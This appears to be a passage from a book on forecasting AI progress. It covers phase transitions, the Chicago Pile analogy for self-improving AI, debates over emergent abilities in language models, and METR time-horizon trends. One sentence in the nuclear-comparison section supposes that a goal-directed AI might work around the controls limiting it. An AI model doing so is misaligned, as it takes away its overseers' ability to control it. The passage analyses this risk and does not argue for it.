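The sum is 10 events at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. When m is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the expected number of events per round grows exponentially.

Here m is the control parameter. The order parameter is the chance that a chain started by a single event never dies out, which is zero until m passes 1. If events trigger others independently and at random, this chance follows the percolation equation, with m in place of c. Just above the threshold, most chains still die out. At m = 1.1, only 18% continue indefinitely.

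How fast a chain grows also depends on its generation time, the length of one round. At m = 1.01, the number of events doubles about every 70 rounds. That takes just over a minute if a round lasts a second, and almost six years if it lasts a month.

### Folds and hysteresis

Some systems have two stable states under the same conditions. The simplest equation with this property is

dx/dt = h + x − x³

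where x is the state of the system and h is a push from outside. A cold magnet behaves roughly like this, with x as its magnetisation and h as an external magnetic field. The x term represents self-reinforcement, since atoms that have lined up pull others into line, and the −x³ term keeps x from growing forever.

With h at zero, x can rest at −1 or at 1. The resting point at 0 is unstable, so the slightest nudge sends x towards one of the other two. As h rises, the lower stable state and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet at x = −0.58 when h reaches 0.385, and both disappear. Only the upper state remains, near 1.15, so x jumps there.

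The table follows x as h rises slowly from −0.4 to 0.4 and then falls back.

| h | x while h rises | x while h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

When h is between −0.385 and 0.385, the state depends on the system's history as well as on h, a property called hysteresis. After the jump, reducing h from 0.4 to 0.38 lowers x only from 1.16 to 1.15. The system returns to the lower state only when h falls below −0.385.

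The jump takes time because, just past the threshold, x moves slowly through the region where the lower state used to be. At h = 0.395 this takes about 24 units of time, whereas at h = 0 x recovers from a small disturbance in about half a unit. If h falls back below the threshold early in the crossing, x can still return to the lower state.

The percolation and chain-reaction models have no hysteresis. If someone removes links at random, the giant cluster shrinks along the same curve on which it grew, and a chain reaction starts to die out as soon as m falls below 1 again. Someone who claims that a change in AI will be both sudden and irreversible therefore has to identify both a threshold and something that would hold the new state in place.

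### Tipping by drift, noise or speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. The same classification appears in the 2020 review *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system*.

In bifurcation-induced tipping, a condition drifts past the point where a stable state disappears, as when h passes 0.385 in the fold.

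Noise can also tip a system before it reaches that point. In the fold, a random disturbance has to move x past the unstable point, which takes a push of 1 when h is 0, 0.45 when h is 0.3 and only 0.11 when h is 0.38. A noisy system will therefore often tip early, at a time that nobody can predict exactly. Ashwin and colleagues describe a simple climate model by Alfonso Sutera in which noise alone moves the Earth between a warm and a cold state about every 100,000 years, close to the observed average.

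The remaining kind, rate-dependent tipping, happens when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Ashwin and colleagues give an example that simplifies to

dx/dt = (x + u)² − 1

where u is the outside condition. For any fixed u, x has a stable resting state at −u − 1. If u rises steadily, this state keeps moving and x follows a little behind. At a speed of 0.5, x trails by 0.29. At any speed above 1, x falls too far behind, and the equation sends it off to infinity.

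No level of u is dangerous in this example, so a forecaster looking for a critical level would find none. Anyone who warns that AI is nearing a tipping point should specify which kind they mean. Critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from disturbances, can precede tipping caused by a slow drift past a threshold but need not precede the other two kinds.

### What a phase-transition claim must supply

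A claim that an AI capability undergoes a phase transition should rest on more than a steep curve. It should name a control parameter, an order parameter and an interaction between parts that produces the transition. It should also predict the threshold, preferably before anyone has crossed it.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that most claims about language models fall short. Temperature is a single quantity, but the usual control parameter for language models, "scale", combines model size with the amount and content of training data. An experimenter could partly fix this by varying one of these three factors and holding the other two constant.

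The order parameter is harder to identify. A benchmark score measures behaviour, and Krakauer and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show that a network has entered a new phase. For example, a computer program missing its final control loop may not work at all, and adding the loop makes its performance jump even though the rest of the program stays the same. Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence more persuasive when a change in a network's internal structure accompanies a gain in performance, as a few studies have reported.

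The same parts can behave very differently depending on how they connect. In the Ising model, atoms on a flat grid form a magnet below the critical temperature, but the same atoms in a single row don't form one at any temperature above absolute zero. So the fact that AI models contain billions of interacting parts is not enough to show that they undergo phase transitions.

A good fit near the threshold doesn't identify the interaction either. Magnets and fluids follow the same curves near their critical points, even though they are made of different things. McKenzie warns that a theory can match experiments and still be wrong about the underlying parts.

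### The nuclear comparison

The best-known threshold argument about self-improving AI compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates the argument with the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that m, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of a pile of uranium and graphite.

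Fermi's team kept the pile below the threshold with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and then pulled out the last rod in steps. At each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, as the formula 1/(1 − m) predicts when there is a steady supply of stray neutrons. Before the last step, Fermi announced that the count would keep climbing. With m at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes and grew 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before he shut the pile down.

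Yudkowsky's earlier essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, contrasts this with an m of 0.9994, at which each stray neutron would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in total and the count would have levelled off again.

The doubling took as long as two minutes because a uranium atom releases about 0.6% of its neutrons after a delay. Without these delayed neutrons, m was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought m to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the margin between a controllable reactor and an explosion at 0.65%.

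The table compares the pile with AI research. R, the reproduction number from the earlier chapter on AI research, measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

| Part of the model | Uranium pile | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Control parameter | New neutrons per neutron (m) | Further improvement per improvement (R) |
| Order parameter | Growth rate of the neutron count | Growth rate of a small extra gain in capability |
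| Interaction | Neutrons split atoms, which release neutrons | Better AI makes research on AI more productive |
| Threshold | m = 1, between layers 56 and 57 | R = 1, at an unknown level of capability |
| Time per round | About 0.1 seconds on average | Months for a training run, years for a chip factory |

Yudkowsky uses the pile to describe three views of self-improving AI. Below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. Slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of an economy that was already growing exponentially. Far above 1 and with short rounds, AI improves itself faster than people can respond. His argument for the last view is that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence, even though humans could never redesign their own brains as an AI could redesign its software.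 He concedes in the 2008 essay that this is a sample of one, from a process very unlike human thought.

The distinction between immediate and delayed neutrons has a close counterpart in AI. In the two-sector example from the earlier chapter, an extra 1% of AI labour led to a further 0.8% through software and 0.25% through chips. The total, 1.05, is above 1 only because of chips, just as Fermi's pile was above 1 only because of delayed neutrons, so the time it takes to design and make chips would limit how fast the loop accelerated. If software alone brought the total above 1, the loop could accelerate before any new chips were made. We therefore can't tell much about how long people would have to react just from knowing that a loop is above 1.

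The comparison fails in at least three ways. Fermi's neutrons repeated the same reaction, so m stayed almost constant. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, an AI can't make the same improvement to the same code twice, so R can change with every discovery. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a strong loop could weaken. If the cost of training is split evenly between two processes and AI improves only one, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if that process becomes free.

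A nuclear pile goes from a steady neutron count to exponential growth when its multiplication factor crosses 1. But in AI research, capability grows on both sides of the threshold, so a loop that "fizzles" could still produce very capable systems.

Finally, as Yudkowsky says, uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out. An AI with goals might work around whatever was limiting it, which would make its feedback loop harder to control than a nuclear pile with the same growth parameters.

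Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* why the comparison is not evidence that AI will advance as abruptly as nuclear weapons did. The best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and there was nothing in between. Critical mass explains very little of that jump. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, so even steady progress from then until 1945 would have packed about a thousand years of earlier progress into seven. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

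By the standard above, the comparison has the form of a phase-transition model, because it specifies the control parameter, the order parameter and the interaction, and the threshold of 1 follows from the arithmetic of any chain. But Fermi also knew how much each layer of bricks added to m, so he could predict where the threshold would be. Nobody can yet say how much a better model or a larger budget adds to R. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* accepts that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood the pile, and argues that not knowing the threshold is a reason to stop adding bricks. This argument for caution gives no estimate of how close the threshold is, or whether AI research can reach it at all.

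### Estimates of feedback strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9% per ECI point. Dividing this by the 15% that the loop needs gives a feedback strength, m, of about 0.6. By the formula 1/(1 − m), each improvement in algorithms would then eventually lead to 2.5 times as much improvement in total. If m were 0.9, it would lead to ten times as much, so feedback can matter a great deal even below the threshold.

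The 0.6 figure is very uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind it call the calibration "very loose" and say the least certain part is how much improvements in models speed up algorithmic progress. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

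R may cross 1 without a visible jump in capability. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the transition is continuous because the growth rate of a small extra gain passes smoothly through zero at the threshold. In one scenario, R starts at 0.75, passes 1 when capability is 11% of the way to its ceiling, peaks at 1.06, and is below 1 again at 30%. Capability reaches half of its ceiling in year 13 instead of year 24, partly because of this brief, weak episode above 1. Progress can also be fast below the threshold. In another scenario, R never reaches 1, yet capability gets to 80% of the ceiling 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. The settings in both scenarios are illustrative.

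The paper also shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold when each of them is below it. Suppose each improvement at either of two rival laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, which copies or builds on it. Each laboratory on its own has an R of 0.7, so its gains would die out. Together they have an R of 1.1, but a laboratory that measured only its own feedback would wrongly conclude that the loop was safely below 1.

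## Sudden gains in neural networks

The thresholds in the last chapter concern the pace of AI research as a whole. Researchers have also reported thresholds in individual neural networks. These networks seem unable to do a task until they reach a certain size or amount of training, and then quickly become good at it. If such thresholds are real, a capability could appear with little warning even while research moves at a steady pace.

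### Emergent abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its average error, called the training loss, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

Scores on particular tasks, however, can stay at chance in small models and be much higher in large ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and compared the change to a phase transition. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

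| Task | Model family | Parameters at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion |

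The critical size differs between the tasks in this list, and it can vary even for one task. On many MMLU topics, the model Gopher needed 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla succeeded with 70 billion and about the same computing power.

A model's failure at a task was also a poor predictor of whether a larger model would fail. The largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. PaLM later beat chance because it was larger, without the architectural changes they had suggested.

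### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
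|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily as the model improves, while the last column rises sharply. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

The same reasoning gives a full curve of accuracy against model size. If the loss per token is ℓ, the model picks the right token with probability e^(−ℓ) and gets an answer of n tokens right with probability e^(−nℓ). If ℓ also falls as a power of model size, then accuracy plotted against the logarithm of size is a Gompertz curve, the lopsided S-curve from the chapter on logistic growth. Longer answers move this curve towards larger models without making it steeper. For example, if the loss halves whenever model size quadruples, a model must be 100 times as large to reach a given accuracy on ten-token answers as on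 single tokens.

Krakauer and colleagues cite results on three-digit addition that seem to show a sudden gain. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer consisted of three independent tokens, the accuracy per token would have been 22%, 43% and 93%, a fast but much less abrupt rise. Most of the gain also falls between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where there were no models to test.

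Small tests can make gains look more sudden because they often record a low success rate as zero. A model that gets half of its tokens right will produce a correct ten-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that even the smallest models scored above chance when they still graded whole answers but used many more questions.

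Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks if the model gives the right option the highest probability, however small the margin. On tasks where the LaMDA models had seemed to jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared under a score based on the probabilities the models gave to each option. The researchers also created jumps deliberately, by scoring image classifiers on whether they classified several images in a row correctly. Classifiers that had improved smoothly then seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

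Some jumps could also appear by chance, because BIG-Bench's about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families allow nearly 90,000 combinations. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the analysis produced some of the reported cases, not that real emergence is impossible.

### Gains that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explained the sudden gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, because it did not account for the jumps on classification tasks or let them predict the model size at which a score would rise.

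A smoother score is also not always better. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so a score that counts wrong digits treats them as equally good, even though 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. A curve based on such a score can rise smoothly without measuring progress towards being able to add.

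The most direct evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 benchmarks, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

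On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which its scores began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly 11% on (geometric) average.

This threshold remained when Du and colleagues used continuous scores for the exam questions. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2, then rose. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities (lower is better), improved earlier, but a model can improve this score without learning the answers. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives every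 option 25% scores 0.75. The models' scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues found a break in trend, since the scores start from chance and climb gradually. The exact figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer, so other developers can't compare their losses with it directly.

A more practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A program that fails because of one wrong token is little use to someone who can't fix it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers often discover new abilities by seeing how people use a model, and a model's usefulness depends on the strict score. If researchers find a smooth alternative only after the strict score has jumped, they have explained the jump in hindsight. In the ten-token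 example, a forecaster could describe the rise in per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 as smooth, but users would see the failure rate drop from 65% to 10%.

By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring methods explain some but not all of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

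### Changes during training

Many of the sharp changes inside models occur during a single training run. These are a separate phenomenon from the jumps that Wei and colleagues described, which come from comparing finished models of different sizes. In the terms of the last chapter, the control parameter is the amount of training for changes within a run and model size for the jumps between models.

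The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes how small networks learning modular arithmetic first memorised their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. After many more passes through the same examples, they abruptly began to get the new ones right.

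In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112. The network learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation. This mechanism developed gradually, alongside the memorised answers, while performance on new examples was still poor. Performance jumped when further training removed the memorised answers. A measure of the mechanism would have given advance warning of the jump, but Nanda and colleagues could construct one only after working out how the trained network performed the addition.

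It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Lubana and colleagues note that explanations of grokking usually involve a network that has memorised its whole training set, whereas a language model rarely sees the same text more than a few times. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could still fit some patterns, such as addition, long before it fits the text as a whole.

Induction heads are an example from language models. An induction head is a mechanism that continues a repeated pattern. If the name "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and the model reads "Ada" again, the induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and predicts the word that followed it, "Lovelace". This takes two components in different layers. The first labels each token with the token before it, and the second uses those labels to find the match.

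In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied how induction heads form. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that all of their models with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at the same time as the induction heads formed. Before the change, the earlier text in the input improved the models' predictions by less than 0.15 nats, making the correct next token at most about 16% more probable. Afterwards, the improvement was about 0.4 nats, or 49%.

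The gain was about the same in models of different sizes. A comparison of finished models with two or more layers would therefore show no threshold, even though each had changed abruptly during training. The change was less sudden internally, because the components that label tokens developed before the components that use the labels.

Hong and Hong report a transition in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, trained to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. In five training runs with different random starting points, the average length of the real words it produced rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of non-words peaked around step 250 and then fell sharply, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

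Hong and Hong see this as evidence of a phase transition that does not depend on the choice of score, because their measures are continuous. But a string of characters counts as a word only if every character is right, so each word is still scored all-or-nothing. Steady improvement in predicting characters could therefore produce a fairly sudden increase in long words. Their case would be stronger if they had found a change in the network's internal mechanism at the same point, as Olsson and colleagues did.

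### A percolation model of emergence

The last chapter described percolation, in which scattered links suddenly join many nodes into one large cluster. Lubana and colleagues use it to explain how a neural network learns to combine things it has never seen together.

In one study, researchers trained small language models on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall" or "walks". Entities and properties belong to ten classes, and a sentence may combine only members of the same class, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The models had to write valid sentences, put scrambled sentences back in order, and build sentences around given words.

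The models learned in three phases. They picked up the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, their success at matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to near-perfect. Soon afterwards, they suddenly improved at unscrambling and building sentences around given words, two tasks that depend on these skills. In the third phase, after roughly 10,000 steps, they started to learn which descriptions suit which entities, including pairs that had never appeared in training.

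The percolation model covers this third phase. Its nodes are entities and properties, and its links are the pairs that occur together in the training text. Suppose the text mentions a man walking, a stoic man and a lawyer walking. No sentence mentions a stoic lawyer, but a path leads from "lawyer" to "walking" to "man" to "stoic", so a model could infer that lawyers can be stoic. "Telephone" has no path to these words, so a model has no basis for combining it with them. Once most of a class belongs to one connected cluster, a model can in principle infer nearly all of the class's valid pairs.

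With E entities and P properties, the large cluster appears when about √(E × P) random pairs are linked. Each class in the experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is therefore about 402 links, or 0.25% of the possible pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties would double the threshold.

Lubana and colleagues tested the model by changing the number of descriptive properties. As they added more, the third phase started later, but the timing of the earlier phases didn't change. They report that the percolation model predicts this delay. The model therefore meets the last chapter's criteria for a phase-transition claim, because it specifies the parts and how they interact, and predicts how the threshold moves.

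But the formula does not predict the training step at which the third phase begins. The training text can include up to 15% of a class's pairs, about 60 times the threshold, so having enough pairs in the text does not by itself start the phase. A model presumably has to see a pair many times before the pair works as a reliable link. Applying the theory to a commercial language model would be much harder, because nobody has a list of the nodes and links in its training data.

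Lubana and colleagues would reserve "emergence" for cases where several tasks improve together because the network has learned a structure the tasks share. Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that a simpler description of the system become possible. Engineers, for example, can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without tracking each molecule. A change need not be sudden to qualify, but researchers would have to identify a compact internal mechanism that accounts for the new ability. By this standard, induction heads are a better candidate than anything in Wei and colleagues' table, because a short description of the mechanism explains how a model continues any repeated sequence.

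### Differences between training runs

Most studies of emergent abilities train only one model at each size because large models are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this can be misleading. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing almost completely.

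Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores zero, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in a straight line, from 9% to 81%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see a few zeros followed by a jump to 90%, and another researcher using different random seeds could see the jump at a different size.

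The addition task still had a real threshold. No model succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when Zhao and colleagues varied the width instead, fewer than two units of width. Successful runs appeared abruptly at that point, but most runs continued to fail until the models were considerably larger. Someone with a single run at each size would therefore have put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on a mix of news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, almost every run scored near zero. At 10%, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25% or more, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% or more. A model three times as large did so consistently at 10%.

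The split also appeared in the loss on the questions, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created it. It mostly separated models that had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer from those that had not, which is very different from a sudden gain in knowledge. Retraining a few layers is also only a proxy for training large models from scratch, and nobody has trained enough of them from scratch to know how much frontier models depend on their seeds.

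### Prediction from smaller models

How well a developer can predict a sudden gain depends on what causes it. If the cause is long answers, the prediction can be quite good, because the developer can measure accuracy per token in small models, extend the trend, and calculate how often a larger model will get the whole answer right. The main difficulty is that errors are not really independent, so the calculation is approximate. Many tasks also lack a meaningful partial score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of code generation, where a program either passes its tests or fails them.

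Thresholds like the one Du and colleagues found are harder to predict, because small models that haven't reached the threshold all score at chance, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Developers can accurately forecast a larger model's training loss, so if they knew that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2, they could calculate how large a model they need. But Du and colleagues learned that figure by training models past it, and they see no guarantee that further thresholds exist at lower losses.

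Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, can provide an earlier signal. In 2024 Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models begin to rise above chance at smaller sizes than models without this extra training. By measuring how this threshold moves with the amount of fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times as much training compute would show an ability. That is useful to a developer planning the next model, but a new generation of models can use more than four times the compute of the last.

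The work on random seeds suggests that developers could also train many small models and track the share that succeed. If the share rises from 2% to 10% as models grow, a developer can expect success to become common, even though the typical model still fails. A forecast for a single expensive training run should therefore include the probability of success and the likely score if the run succeeds.

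All these methods assume that people will use the larger model the same way as the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters, so the technique would have looked useless in tests on small models. New prompts or software tools can also raise a model's abilities without further training.

### Single skills and aggregate indices

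A sudden gain in one skill can barely show in an index that combines many, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index were a simple average of its 41 benchmarks, a jump from zero to 80% on one benchmark would add less than 2 points. The index actually fits one number to all the scores, which also limits the influence of any single score.

The average of many skills can rise smoothly even if each skill improves in a sudden jump, as long as the jumps happen at different times. If 100 skills each went from zero to 100% overnight, at evenly spaced dates over ten years, their average would rise by 10 points a year. The training loss is also an average, taken over a huge number of small predictions. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the loss on MMLU questions split into clusters, but the overall training loss varied smoothly from run to run. Lubana and colleagues likewise saw sharper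 drops in the loss on individual tasks than in the total loss.

An aggregate score would show a threshold if many skills crossed it together. Four of Du and colleagues' twelve benchmarks began to improve at a loss of about 2.2, and the other eight improved throughout. If every score rose at the same rate once it began to improve, the average of all twelve would rise 50% faster below that loss than above it.

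## Fitting the rival curves to data on AI progress

Since 2025, forecasters have fitted exponentials, S-curves and hyperbolas to broad measures of AI progress, often using results for the same few dozen models. Some found signs of a plateau, while others projected a singularity months away. Much of the disagreement comes from which number they plot and how they weigh errors on short tasks against errors on long ones.

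### Conclusions that depend on the scale

As with the Elo ratings of chess programs, the same progress in time horizons can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. A horizon can become infinite while the underlying ability improves only modestly.

Suppose an AI agent makes fatal mistakes at random moments, at an average rate of 0.1 per hour of task. Its 50% horizon is 0.69/0.1, or 6.9 hours. If developers cut the mistake rate by 0.01 per hour every year, the horizon doubles to 13.9 hours after five years, reaches 69 hours after nine, and becomes infinite in year 10, when the mistakes stop. This is the hyperbola from the running example, multiplied by 6.9. But the agent has only gone from fairly reliable to perfectly reliable on one kind of task. The singularity remains if we plot the logarithm of the horizon, but disappears if we plot the mistake rate, because the rate only falls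 to zero, its lowest possible value.

Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the scale. The logistic in the running example has one around year 20 on a linear scale, but on a log scale its growth slows from the start.

Some conclusions hold on any scale that ranks the AI models in the same order. If one laboratory took six months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another took twelve, the first was twice as fast over that stretch. A jump in the curve is still a jump on another such scale, and a sharp bend stays at the same date if the conversion between scales is smooth. But a forecaster who calls progress linear, exponential or accelerating has to assume that equal steps on the axis are equal steps in ability.

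METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the data determine the relation. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

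The best models crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The scale may therefore explain some of the growth in those two years, but it can't explain the growth since then.

### METR's exponential trend

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, covered models released since 2019. METR plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which amounts to fitting an exponential to the horizon. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, which fitted much worse. It considered a logistic a poor choice because growth showed no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data could produce very different ceilings.

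Models soon became too capable for the original tasks to measure well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares doubling times on the old and new sets.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
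| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On either set of tasks, time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

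Estimates for the newest models are the least certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used rougher estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

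By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results looked roughly on trend.

METR then added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Growth from one hour in February 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is one doubling every 4.4 months, so the exact pace still depends on the tasks and the period.

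Errors in the human completion times affect the height of the curve much more than its slope. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

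If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the trend suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks makes a much larger difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Converting ECI scores into METR time horizons gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

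The 26.7 hours is a conversion rather than a measurement, so the exact ratios are uncertain. If the ratio for OpenAI stayed at 133, or about seven doublings, its internal horizon would follow the same exponential as the benchmark, about two years behind. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continued, the lag would keep growing, and forecasters could not use the benchmark's doubling time for real work.

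Another reason for caution is that the 3.6-month doubling describes tasks on which success is much easier to check than on tasks that need judgement. METR gave models one task of the latter kind, designing new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

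### An S-curve with a ceiling of about three hours

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that a plateau was also plausible and that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not to make a firm forecast of their own.

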